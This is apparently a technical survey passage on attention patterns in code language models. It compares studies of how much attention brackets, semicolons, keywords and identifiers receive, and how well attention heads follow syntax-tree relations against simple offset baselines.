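# Attention to frequent tokens in code models: semicolons, brackets and keywords

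## How attention works in models of code

Language models trained on source code are transformers, neural networks that process a program as a sequence of small units called tokens. Components called attention heads set how much each token draws on every other token. In models of code, these heads often put much of their weight on semicolons, brackets and reserved words such as `return`, and less on the tokens that the program's grammar connects. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) give a Java example in *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*. In the call `isBug(error)`, `isBug` is a function and `error` is its argument, or input. They examined the head that best links functions to their arguments in CuBERT, a code model from 2020, and found that `isBug` gives the most weight to the closing bracket. The same head correctly links the function to its argument in `subscriber.onError(ex)`,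 so it does not always favour the bracket.

### From source text to tokens

A compiler first splits source text into code tokens, the units that the language's grammar defines. It always splits `x+1` into three tokens (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025, *TokDrift*), and extra spaces make no difference. Keywords, such as `if`, `else` and `return`, are words that the language reserves. Identifiers, such as `x` and `isBug`, are names that the programmer chose. Delimiters, which separate or enclose code, are semicolons, brackets, commas, colons and, in Python, line ends. The remaining tokens are mostly operators (`+`, `>`) and literals (`1`, `"hello"`).

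A language model has its own tokenizer, which splits code by frequency instead of grammar. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and learns from a large body of text which ones to merge into longer fragments. These fragments need not match anything a compiler would recognize. In an example from Li and colleagues, the tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the dot, it produces a dot and a whole word instead, and adding that space was enough to turn a model's wrong translation of the program into a correct one. The tokenizer can also merge punctuation, so that an empty pair of brackets becomes one token.

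In *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code*, Kanade, Maniatis and colleagues (2020) prepared code for CuBERT by running Python's own tokenizer, then splitting the results into subwords from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The first step kept keywords intact. In the second, the identifier `snake_case` could become `sna`, `ke`, `_`, `ca`, `se`. The very common `i=0` stayed three tokens because the researchers wanted to keep operators separate from their operands. A bracket in CuBERT is therefore its own token, so the attention weight it receives is easy to measure. In many current models, a semicolon may share a token with the bracket before it.

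To compare attention with grammar, researchers have to merge subword weights into weights per code token, and their methods differ. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, a study of English, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) add up the weights that go to the pieces of a split word and average the weights that come from them, so the weights from each word still sum to 1. Shen and colleagues do the same. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, average instead. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, also average, and they cite the English study for the procedure but describe it as an average.

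Adding and averaging the attention to an identifier's pieces can give different rankings. Suppose a head gives the three pieces of an identifier 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, and gives a semicolon 0.20. The identifier ranks above the semicolon if its pieces are added (0.30) but below it if they are averaged (0.10). Delimiters and short keywords usually consist of one piece, so averaging lowers the scores of long identifiers but not theirs. This biases the count towards frequent tokens, whatever the model does. It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, ran their experiments once on code that the tokenizer had left unsplit and once on split code with the pieces combined, and got similar results.

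### Syntax trees

Take a short Java function that returns its input, or 9 if the input is larger:

```java
int cap(int x) {
    if (x > 9) {
        return 9;
    } else {
        return x;
    }
}
```

The function has 25 code tokens. Twelve of them, nearly half, are delimiters (brackets and semicolons). Six are keywords (counting `int`), four are identifiers, two are literals and one is an operator.

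A parser turns this row of tokens into a syntax tree, which records which parts belong to which. The branch for the `if` statement looks roughly like this:

```text
if statement
├── test:       x > 9
├── body:       return 9
└── otherwise:  return x
```

The syntax tree omits brackets and semicolons because the parser needs them only to find where each part of the code begins and ends. Similarly, Shen and colleagues note that the Python statement `A = B` becomes an assignment with target `A` and value `B`, without the equals sign.

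Researchers derive syntax relations from such a tree. Each relation runs from a source token to a target span, which may be one token or a whole block. In `cap`, one relation links `if` to `else`, eleven tokens later, and a longer body would increase that distance. Another links `if` to its body. The tree can also distinguish cases that look alike in the text. Anand and colleagues compare `if var1:` with `if var1 == var2:` in Python. In both, `var1` comes right after `if`, but in the tree it is two steps from `if` in the first and three in the second, because the comparison adds a level.

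### How a head computes its weights

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Inside the model every token is a vector, a list of numbers. Each head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a textbook treatment, glosses the query as the information a position seeks and the key as what a position offers. The weight that token *i* gives token *j* is

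$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token *i*, $k_j$ is the key of token *j*, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key match. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum is the operation called softmax.

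Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the code model CodeBERT, $d_k$ is 64, so a typical score would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by 8 brings it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step softmax would enter regions where training barely changes the model. Some later papers omit the division from the formula, which does not affect which token scores highest, because the division shrinks every score in the row by the same factor.

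Here is one row of attention weights worked by hand for `isBug(error);`, using invented numbers. The token giving out weight is `isBug`. Its query is (1, 2, 0, 1), so $d_k$ is 4 and we divide each score by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `isBug` | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.043 |
| `(` | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.118 |
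| `error` | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.194 |
| `)` | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 5 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.527 |
| `;` | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.118 |

The exponentials add up to 23.10. Each weight is its exponential divided by that total, so the weights sum to 1. A head must therefore distribute its full weight even when nothing in the input suits its query, and some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive much of it. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the closing bracket is excluded from the row above, the total falls to 10.92. The weight on `error` then rises from 0.194 to 0.410, the largest in the row, although its own score has not changed.

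The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and outputs the sum. Saad and Sharma stress that a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its value vector is close to zero. Each head has its own matrices, so it computes its own rows of weights. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes them to the next layer.

### The models behind the evidence

Most of the direct evidence comes from three models released in 2020. The largest is CuBERT, with 340 million parameters (learned numbers) and 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all. Kanade and colleagues trained it on 7.4 million Python files, and there is also a Java version. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduces a model of the same name, built for code together with its documentation. It has 125 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Its training data are functions in six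 programming languages, 2.1 million with a description and 6.4 million without one.

Both models treat a program as a plain sequence. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) adds the program's variables and their data flow, a graph showing where each variable's value comes from. In `v = max_value - min_value`, the value of `v` comes from the other two variables. The model applies this graph by adding minus infinity to the attention score of any forbidden pair, which makes the pair's weight exactly zero. A variable in the graph can attend only to itself, the variables that feed it and its own occurrence in the code, while ordinary code tokens can still attend to one another. In part of its training, the model had to predict hidden links in the graph.

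All three models learn mainly by filling gaps. CodeBERT's training hides 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage and has the model restore them from the context on both sides. The models that programmers now use to write code are mostly decoders, which predict the next token from those before it. The same kind of minus-infinity mask blocks every later position. In a decoder, `isBug` therefore cannot give any weight to `error`, which comes after it, and `if` cannot give any to its `else`. Attention between `isBug` and `error` can only be measured from `error` back to `isBug`. Results from models that use context on both sides therefore cannot be assumed to apply to decoders, even for the same programs.

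The two groups also differ in model size. Li and colleagues tested nine open decoders from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest is about ten times the size of CodeBERT and the largest 560 times. Anand and colleagues partly bridge the two groups with models from 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, including a decoder. Researchers also still use attention weights as a practical tool. In *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fetch extra context for a decoder while it writes code. They label the positions where a mistake would do most damage, based partly on how much weight later tokens give to each position. If brackets receive high weight by default, this signal needs some correction.

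Most studies use open models because attention weights exist only inside a running model, and commercial services that return finished text do not normally provide them. Researchers need the model's own files, which both Kanade and colleagues and Feng and colleagues published for their models. Small models also take little computing power to study, or even to train. Sharma and Fard could find no open model of the design they wanted that had learned from code alone, so they trained one on Java in four days on a single graphics card. Even so, CuBERT produces about 100 million attention weights for an input of 512 tokens, the longest that Shen and colleagues allowed. Every study has to reduce these weights to a few numbers, and the meaning of "the heads favour semicolons" depends on how it does so.

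### Three meanings of "favour"

The claim that code models attend heavily to delimiters may be about total weight, meaning that the attention all delimiters receive adds up to a large sum. Sharma and Fard report that identifiers and separators, their term for brackets, commas and semicolons, receive the most attention in their Java model. They suggest this is because these are the most frequent tokens in the code. In `cap`, a head that spread its weight evenly over all 25 tokens would still give the delimiters 48 per cent.

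A token gets excess attention if its share of the attention is larger than its share of the tokens. A good example comes from English text. Clark and colleagues fed BERT passages of up to 128 tokens, in which a special marker between texts appeared twice. An even spread would have given the two markers about 1/64 of the attention, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half, over thirty times as much. Common tokens can also receive relatively little attention. According to *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), CodeBERT gives high weights to Java words like `public` and `static` but lower weights to `if` and `switch`, even though those are common.

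In the `isBug` example, a delimiter or keyword receives attention weight that should have gone to a syntactically related token. This is called frequent-token bias. Establishing it requires a syntax tree to identify the correct token and an assumption that the head should follow that syntactic relation. Counts by token type are not enough.

One of these claims can be true of a row while another is false. Suppose that `if` in `cap` gives 0.28 to `else`, 0.05 to each of the twelve delimiters and 0.01 to each of the other twelve tokens. The delimiters receive 60 per cent of the attention, more than their 48 per cent share of the tokens, but the head's top choice is `else`, the right answer. If `if` instead gives 0.10 to one bracket, 0.02 to each of the other eleven delimiters and about 0.052 to each remaining token, the delimiters receive only 32 per cent, well under their share, but the top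 choice is a bracket.

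## Which kinds of code token receive the most attention

Since 2022, researchers have counted attention by token type in several code models, and their rankings differ. Identifiers come first in one study, modifiers such as `public` and `private` in another, and brackets, method names or operators in others. The studies cover different models and programming languages, but part of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate attention. Some add up all the weight a token type receives, some divide that sum by the number of tokens of that type, and some count how often a weight exceeds a cut-off.

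### Total weight and weight per token

This example uses an invented Java function of 40 tokens. Each token's score is the average attention weight it receives from all 40 tokens. The scores sum to 1, and the example assumes the following values.

| Token type | Tokens | Total weight | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 20 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Identifiers | 12 | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| Keywords other than modifiers | 6 | 0.18 | 0.030 |
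| Modifiers | 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

Delimiters receive the most total attention and modifiers the least, but the ranking of token types reverses completely when attention is averaged per token. If attention were spread evenly, each of the 40 tokens would receive 0.025. Delimiters average less than this, while each modifier receives 2.4 times the even amount.

Average attention per token can mislead when a study pools functions of different lengths. If attention is spread evenly, each token receives 0.05 in a function of 20 tokens but 0.005 in one of 200. A token found mostly in short functions will therefore have a high average even if every head gives it the same attention as the tokens around it.

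### Identifiers and separators lead in total weight

Sharma and Fard took functions from their Java test set, labelled every token with a Java parser and plotted the attention each token type received in each layer of their BERT model. Identifiers received between 30 and 45 per cent until layer 11, but separators received the most in the twelfth and last layer. Operators, keywords, modifiers and data types such as `int` received very little, with data types receiving the least. The researchers call the low values for data types surprising, because every Java variable has a declared type and the compiler depends on it.

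The researchers describe dividing the weight on BERT's special markers by the number of occurrences. The identifier figures, however, make sense only as totals, not as averages of that kind. The weights a token gives out sum to 1, so at most three identifiers could receive 0.30 each, and even the tiny function `cap` has four. Since the figures are totals, the low result for modifiers may mean little more than that a Java method has one or two of them.

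Sharma and Fard also found that identifiers attended mostly to identifiers, often to the same token or its immediate neighbours, and least to data types, modifiers and keywords.

### Modifiers and method names lead per token

*Diet Code Is Healthy* reports the average attention each token receives in CodeBERT as released, without further training. The researchers ran the model on more than 100,000 Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source code, and averaged each token's weight over all layers and heads. Their chart omits tokens that appeared fewer than 50 times. The top keyword was `private`, at 0.0115, sixteen times the weight of `interface`, the lowest. Modifiers such as `private` were followed by `finally` and `return`. Names of data structures, such as `Map` and `List`, also ranked high. The highest weight overall was 0.029, for `boolean`, which is also a Java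 keyword but was evidently left out of the keyword ranking.

These results are more consistent with Sharma and Fard's than they seem, because a type with one or two tokens per method can rank near the bottom in total attention and at the top in attention per token, as in the invented example. But the average does not show that CodeBERT's heads attend to modifiers as such. Modifiers usually open a Java method, so the numbers would be the same if the heads attended most to the beginning of the input, whatever tokens were there. The researchers conjecture that modifiers matter because they mark the start of the method's signature, the line with its name and inputs. Signatures also received the most weight of the 21 statement types they compared, and in Python `def`, which opens a function, was far ahead of every other keyword.

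Function length may also affect these averages, which are not corrected for it as described. Java methods that return a `boolean` are often one-line checks, which would raise the average attention to `boolean`. Length cannot explain the high attention to `finally`, which needs a `try` block before it and so tends to occur in longer methods.

*Diet Code Is Healthy* offers little evidence about delimiters. A heatmap of one Java method shows substantial weight on `}` and `;`, and the researchers suggested that this was because they mark the ends of blocks and statements. However, they also conclude that CodeBERT assigns little attention to tokens that serve only the grammar. A single method is not enough to determine which observation holds more widely.

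To shorten programs, the researchers kept the statements with the highest weights, up to a length limit, and then deleted the lowest-weighted tokens from those statements. Cutting Java functions to 60 per cent of the usual input length roughly halved the time for further training. The score for finding code that matches a description (1 is perfect) fell from 0.74 to 0.71, compared with 0.68 for deleting tokens at random.

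A second study of weight per token, *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022), examined models fine-tuned to describe Java and Python functions in English, repair Java code, and translate Java into C#. The models were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each with a six-layer decoder added to generate the output. The researchers measured the weight that each output token gives to the input, whereas the studies above measured weights within the input. For each of seven token types, they summed the weight over the whole test set and divided it by the number of tokens of that type. They then rescaled the seven results to add up to 100.

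Multiplying each score by its token count, which the paper gives, undoes the division. The last column below shows each product as a share of the sum of all the products. The figures are for CodeBERT translating Java into C#.

| Token type | Tokens | Score per token | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of called methods | 2,065 | 24.3 | 14% |
| The method's own name | 1,033 | 21.4 | 6% |
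| Type names | 2,815 | 20.7 | 16% |
| Local variables | 4,289 | 11.4 | 13% |
| Input variables | 2,859 | 9.6 | 8% |
| Keywords | 3,408 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Others, mostly punctuation and constants | 21,731 | 6.3 | 37% |

The "others" receive the least attention per token but the most in total. They make up 57 per cent of the tokens and receive 37 per cent of the weight. For Java documentation, the same calculation gives them 47 per cent of the weight, again from 57 per cent of the tokens. Mohammadkhani and colleagues say that their choice of types leaves few important tokens among the "others", which holds per token but doesn't mean that the group receives little attention overall.

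For their main result, the researchers grouped the types further. "Naming" combines the method's own name with the two kinds of variable, and "structure" combines called methods, type names and keywords. For CodeBERT, naming scored higher than structure in Java documentation (63 to 29) and repair (56 to 38), but lower in translation (42 to 51). The researchers read this as a sign that the models had learned what each task requires: names for describing code and structure for translating it.

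Adding up averages in this way favors groups with more types. If every token received the same weight, each of the seven types would score 14.3, so naming and structure, with three types each, would score 43, and "others", with one, would score 14. Naming's score in translation is almost exactly this even share. Nearly all of the structure score in translation comes from called methods and type names, many of which are identifiers that a programmer chose, and little comes from keywords. The shift between jobs is real, since the same calculation applies to each, but it is mainly a shift from one kind of name to another.

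### Brackets stand out when researchers count strong weights

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CAT-probing*, measured how often each token type received high attention, rather than its total or average attention. They ran four models on 3,000 samples from each of four programming languages. The models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder (a 2022 code model that also learns from syntax trees) and RoBERTa (a model trained on ordinary text). For each sample, they set a cut-off at the third quartile of the attention weights, so that a quarter of the weights lay above it. They then calculated the share of each token type's weights above the cut-off. A type whose weights were distributed like the rest would score about 0.25.

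They ranked the types within each model, added up the four ranks and kept the types with the lowest sums. They call these "frequent token types", which here means types that often receive high weights, however common they are in the code. The surviving types, from the highest score down, were:

| Language | Most attended token types |
|---|---|
| Go | package name, `=`, type name, `return`, `if`, field name, `"`, `:` |
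| Java | `public`, string literal, `return`, `;`, `)`, `}`, `{`, `,`, `=` |
| JavaScript | `)`, part of a string, identifier, `;`, `{`, `function`, `(`, `,` |
| Python | `for`, `if`, `)`, `]`, `def`, `return`, identifier, `:`, `,`, `=`, `(` |

Brackets appear in all four lists except Go's, and the closing bracket comes first in JavaScript's. The size of the effect also varies by language. The scale of the Java chart ends at about 0.32, not far above the 0.25 expected of an ordinary type, while the Python scale runs to about 0.63. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Python's smaller number of token types, which means attention is divided among fewer of them.

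They also report a large gap between these lists and what human programmers consider important, citing the weight on brackets, but they did not test any programmers. An eye-tracking study, *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026), did find a mismatch, but it concerned the names of called methods, which get more attention from neural models than from people.

The Python list conflicts with *Diet Code Is Healthy*, where `def` ranks first and both `for` and `if` rank below `while`. Both studies include CodeBERT, so the models alone do not explain the conflict. Counting the weights that pass a cut-off, as Chen and colleagues do, can rank keywords differently from averaging the same weights. Ten weights of 0.03 average 0.03, and all of them pass a cut-off of 0.025. One weight of 0.5 and nine of 0.01 average 0.059, but only one of the ten passes. A keyword that receives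 moderate weight from many tokens will therefore rank high in the count, while one that receives a lot of weight from a few tokens will rank high in an average.

The choice of layer may matter too. Chen and colleagues use the last layer, where separators overtook identifiers in Sharma and Fard's model, while *Diet Code Is Healthy* averages over all twelve. The pattern across layers also varies between models. In *LayerCake* (2025), a study of language models answering questions in English, punctuation received the most attention in the first five layers, and attention to content words rose in the middle layers. The punctuation figure includes the marker that opens the text, which may explain some of punctuation's lead.

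### The CAT-score

Chen and colleagues built their lists as a first step towards measuring whether attention follows a program's structure. Their CAT-score compares two tables, each with a row and a column for every token. The first holds the attention weights $A_{ij}$, averaged over the heads of a layer, and the second holds the distances $D_{ij}$, the number of steps between two tokens in the syntax tree. Unlike the tree shown earlier for `cap`, theirs keeps brackets and commas and has extra links between neighbouring tokens.

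$$\text{CAT-score} = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\left[A_{ij} > \theta_A \text{ and } D_{ij} < \theta_D\right]}{\sum_{C}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\left[A_{ij} > \theta_A \text{ or } D_{ij} < \theta_D\right]}$$

The outer sum runs over the code samples $C$, and the bold 1 is 1 for a pair that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The attention cut-off $\theta_A$ is the third quartile of the weights, and the distance cut-off $\theta_D$ is the first quartile of the distances. The score is the number of pairs that are both strongly attended and close in the tree, divided by the number that are either or both. If 40 pairs are strongly attended, 40 are close and 16 are both, the score is 16/64, or 0.25. If a quarter of all pairs met each condition and the two conditions were unrelated, the score would be about 1/7, or 0.14.

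GraphCodeBERT scored highest, followed by CodeBERT and then RoBERTa. The three models ranked in the same order on code summarization, which Chen and colleagues take as support for the measure. UniXcoder did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to its different training. Agreement across three models is weak support, particularly when a fourth is an exception. In all four models, the score generally fell from the early layers to the late ones. The researchers' explanation is that attention gradually concentrates on a few special tokens.

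The score leaves out most of the program because Chen and colleagues compute it only on the rows and columns of the most attended token types. What remains depends heavily on the language. In one of their Java examples, the filter keeps nine of 22 tokens, which are `public`, `return`, a comma, two semicolons and four brackets. It removes every identifier. In a Go example, it keeps seven of 27 tokens, which are `return` and six names, and removes all the brackets. The score therefore mainly describes how delimiters attend to one another in Java and how names do in Go. It cannot measure whether a function name attends to its argument if the filter has removed one or both of them.

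### Current code generators

These models all date from 2022 or earlier and process the input in both directions. The most detailed count for the decoders now used to generate code comes from Duan and colleagues, whose retrieval system uses attention to find positions where an error would be especially harmful. For each token, they averaged the five largest weights it receives from later tokens and flagged it if the average exceeded 0.05. They also flagged tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with high uncertainty. In four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, between 5 and 11 per cent of tokens met at least one of these three conditions.

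Duan and colleagues broke the flagged tokens down by syntax type for one model, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, on Python code. Among tokens flagged for attention alone, operators were 1.86 times as common as in the code overall, and delimiters made up a large share. Among tokens flagged only as wrong predictions, keywords were about six times as common as usual. The researchers conclude that the model's attention centres on delimiters and operators, and its errors on keywords.

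The evidence is better for operators than for delimiters. Brackets, commas and colons are common in the language, so a large share of delimiters would show an excess only if it were higher than their usual frequency. Duan and colleagues also left out indentation, which marks code blocks in Python as curly brackets do in Java. Their attention-only group excludes highly attended tokens that the model got wrong or was unsure about, but there were few of these, so the exclusion probably changes little. The count also covers only tokens with a few very strong weights, which is a more important limit because the rest of the attention could be distributed quite differently.

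*Droid* (2025) presents models that distinguish AI-written from human-written code, and much of their attention also goes to punctuation such as colons, semicolons and arrows. The researchers call these results somewhat noisy. They also used a second method, which traces a prediction back through the model's gradients, and found that long comments and detailed explanations had a significant effect on the classification.

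Few other counts exist for current open-weight models, though there are tools for making them. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a program that records attention while a decoder generates code, with small Qwen models as examples. The program's rules for classifying tokens would affect any ranking. When a model's token covers parts of several code tokens, the program assigns it to the type with the highest priority, and identifiers rank above delimiters. A token that joined the end of a name to an opening bracket would therefore count as an identifier, and the bracket would not be counted.

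The second setting concerns position. Esmaeili defines a token's "attention mass" as the average weight it receives from later tokens, but the published formula divides every token's total weight by the same number, one less than the length of the text. In a text of 101 tokens, the first can receive weight from 100 later tokens and the ninety-first from only ten, yet the formula divides both totals by 100. Tokens near the beginning, such as `def` and the function's name, would score higher just because more tokens come after them.

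### Attention by type and knowledge of syntax

A model can predict a token type well even when that type receives little attention. Sharma and Fard hid all the tokens of one type at a time and checked whether their model filled the gaps with tokens of the right type. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 for modifiers and 0.96 for operators, although both had received very little attention. Identifiers, which received the most attention, scored 0.93. Keywords and data types scored lower, at 0.79 and 0.78, and the researchers suggest that low attention was the cause. They also suggest that modifiers were easy to predict because Java has so few of them. Since two of the four types that received little attention scored near the top, the results give little reason to think that attention to a token type tracks how well the model has learned it.

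Tallies also discard which token gave the weight. Suppose that in `f(a); g(b);`, one head has `f` giving 0.6 to `a` and `g` giving 0.6 to `b`, while another has `f` giving 0.6 to `b` and `g` giving 0.6 to `a`, with all other weights the same. The first head links each function to its own argument and the second links each to the other's argument, but identifiers receive the same total, average and number of weights above any cut-off in both heads.

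## Testing attention heads on syntax relations

Shen and colleagues tested whether attention heads link related tokens, such as a function and its argument, by comparing each head's strongest attention weights with the program's syntax tree. On average, even the best heads in code models found the related token less often than a rule that always picks the token a fixed number of places ahead. In English and German, the best heads did much better than the same kind of rule.

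### The CodeSyntax dataset

The researchers built a dataset called CodeSyntax from 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions in CodeSearchNet. They left out any function that appears in the training data of CuBERT or CodeBERT.

Their software extracts the relations from a syntax tree. Each relation takes its name from the type of a node, such as an assignment, and its source and target are the node's children, such as the variable and its value. For some relations, the source is a keyword, such as `if`. The software extracted 1,342,050 relations of 43 types from the Python functions and 864,411 of 39 types from the Java functions.

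Some relation types are much more common than others. A catch-all type that links any node in the tree to its child accounts for 49 per cent of the Python relations and 66 per cent of the Java ones. The Python relations include 110,949 links from a called function to its arguments, but only 48 from an exception handler to the `finally` block after it.

In some types of syntax relations in code, the source and target are also more than 100 tokens apart on average, whereas the English and German relations used for comparison average no more than ten. Shen and colleagues discarded functions over their 512-token limit instead of splitting them. This avoided cutting long relations in half, but it also removed the functions with the longest relations.

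### Scoring the heads

For each relation, the researchers ranked all the tokens in a function by the weight the source token gives them. The top-1 score counts a head as correct if the target token has the largest weight, and the top-3 score counts it as correct if the target is among the three largest. In the worked row for `isBug(error);`, the target `error` ranks second, behind the closing bracket, so the head would be wrong on the top-1 score and right on the top-3 score.

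They scored every head in this way on every relation type and kept only the best head for each type. A model's final score is the unweighted average of these best scores, over 34 types in Python and 38 in Java. The scores for different relations can therefore come from different heads, and a rare relation counts as much as a common one.

A target may be a whole block of code, so there are three versions of the score. A head's choice is right on the first-token score if it is the first token of the target span, on the last-token score if it is the last, and on the any-token score if it is any token in the span. In `cap`, the target of the link from `if` to its body is `return 9;`. Picking `return` is right on the first-token and any-token scores, picking `9` is right only on the any-token score, and picking the semicolon is right on the last-token and any-token scores. The opening curly bracket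 just before `return` is outside the span, so picking it is wrong on all three.

The researchers compared the heads with three baselines that use no model. The offset baseline always picks the token a fixed number of places after the source, using whichever distance from 0 to 512 worked best for each relation type. The keyword baseline picks the next occurrence of a given keyword, also the best one for each type. The combined baseline uses whichever of these two rules scores higher on that type.

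### Results for code

These are the top-1 scores, as percentages.

| Method | Python, first token | Java, first token | Python, any token | Java, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset baseline | 43.6 | 52.7 | 63.6 | 69.4 |
| Keyword baseline | 15.7 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 40.9 |
| Combined baseline | 49.4 | 60.4 | 66.8 | 75.7 |
| CuBERT | 39.2 | 39.7 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 36.3 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
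| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 34.7 | 49.4 | 59.8 |

Every model falls below the offset baseline on the first-token score in both languages. The gap nearly closes on the any-token score, and CuBERT passes the offset baseline, though not the combined one. Part of the gain in Java comes from semicolons, which the answer key includes in many targets.

RoBERTa, which has CodeBERT's design but no training on code, had a slightly higher first-token score than CodeBERT in Python, and Shen and colleagues conclude that training on programs as plain sequences of tokens does not help a model learn syntax relations. However, CodeBERT's first-token score is 1.6 points higher in Java, and its any-token score is higher in both languages, by 6.6 points in Python. Training on code seems to help heads find the right block, even if it does little to help them find the block's first token.

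GraphCodeBERT, which was also trained on data flow, scored 39.3 on the first-token measure for Python. That is six points above CodeBERT and about the same as the much larger CuBERT, but still below the offset baseline.

The models still trail the combined baseline when they are allowed more choices. With 20 choices per source token, CuBERT scores 91.4 in Python and the combined baseline scores 96.3. Even the weakest model scores 89 at that setting, so the measure hardly separates the methods.

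### Results for English and German

The researchers ran the same kind of test on 48,883 English and 18,459 German sentences with hand-checked grammar. In English, the offset baseline scored 47.1, RoBERTa scored 62.7, and BERT-large, which has the same architecture as CuBERT, scored 64.6. In German, the offset baseline scored 36.3 and the best model, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, scored 67.4.

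A fixed offset works about as well in Python as in English, so the difference between the two languages comes almost entirely from the heads. The clearest example is CodeBERT, which was tested in both. Its best heads scored 59.3 in English and 33.1 in Python. The grammatical relations its heads follow are those between English words.

However, the two tests are not equally hard. An English sentence in this dataset has about 23 relations, roughly one per word, so a head chooses among about two dozen words, while a function may have hundreds of tokens. The targets in English are also single words, while many in code are blocks.

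Attention heads have uneven success in English too. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) compared heads in BERT-large with a simple rule that picks the word at the most common offset for each relation. The best head found the link between a verb and its object 86.4 per cent of the time, against 40.5 for the rule. The gap was smaller for adjectives and the nouns they describe, at 84.0 against 78.7 per cent, because the adjective usually comes right before the noun. A head has little room to improve on such a rule when word order is nearly fixed, and much of a program's grammar is more rigid than English word order.

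### Results by relation

Scores differ greatly between relations, which the averages don't show. CuBERT's best head beats the offset baseline on ten of the 34 Python relation types, equals it on four and trails it on 20. For Java, it beats the baseline on eight of 38, equals it on one and trails it on 29. These are some of the first-token scores for Python.

| Source and target | CuBERT | Offset baseline | Best offset |
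|---|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | 92.7 | 5.7 | 17 |
| `if` body to `else` body | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12 |
| `if` to its body | 31.5 | 23.1 | 7 |
| `if` to its condition | 98.8 | 98.8 | 1 |
| `for` to its body | 30.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Variable to assigned value | 39.8 | 71.2 | 2 |
| `while` condition to body | 16.2 | 48.5 | 4 |
| Function to its arguments | 59.3 | 93.2 | 2 |

The best result is for `if` and `else`. The distance between them varies, so no single offset works often, and the offset baseline scores 5.7 per cent. That low baseline makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the target is always the same word and a head can find it by giving a high score to any `else` in the function. A fairer comparison is with the keyword rule that picks the next `else`, which is wrong only when another `else` comes first.

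In a call such as `function(arg)`, an opening bracket always stands between the function's name and its first argument, so the argument is two tokens after the name, whatever their names. A simple assignment works the same way, with `=` in the middle. The offset of 2 fails for `d["_text"] = r.text`, one of the paper's examples, because the variable on the left is several tokens long. This is one reason the rule scores lower for assignments (71.2) than for calls (93.2).

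The offset in this rule counts code tokens. The baseline is given the boundaries between them, but CuBERT receives subwords, which makes the rule harder for it to copy. The name `snake_case` has five subwords, so in `snake_case(x)`, `x` comes six places after the first subword of the name and two places after the last. A head that always attended two places ahead would find the argument from only the last of the five.

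In Python the condition comes right after `if`, and CuBERT's best head finds the condition's first token 98.8 per cent of the time. In Java a bracket comes between them, and CuBERT's score falls to 58.2, while the offset baseline scores 96.5 by using an offset of 2 instead of 1. For `while`, CuBERT's first-token score falls from 99.3 in Python to 41.9 in Java. Its any-token scores in Java are 98.7 for `if` and 98.8 for `while`, so for both relations it has a head that nearly always picks some part of the condition, but no head that reliably picks the first token.

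Java's `for` loops make the offset baseline look especially strong. Programmers write many of them in the form `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)`, where the test `i < n` always begins seven tokens after `for`. An offset of 7 finds the loop's test 84.8 per cent of the time, while CuBERT's best head finds it 10.5 per cent. Ten of the 38 Java types come from `for` loops, and without them CuBERT's average deficit would fall from 13 points to 7.7.

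Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results for code partly to distance, since many relations in a program connect tokens that are far apart. This fits the heads' low scores on some long relations, such as 7.5 per cent for the link from an `if` condition to the `else` body. But distance does not explain why the heads score below the offset baseline. The baseline does even worse on most long relations, and most of the heads' shortfall comes from short ones, where the target is two or three tokens away.

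### What the heads choose instead

The researchers examined 50 of CuBERT's errors by hand for each of seven relations in each language. The table gives the most common kinds of error, with counts out of 50.
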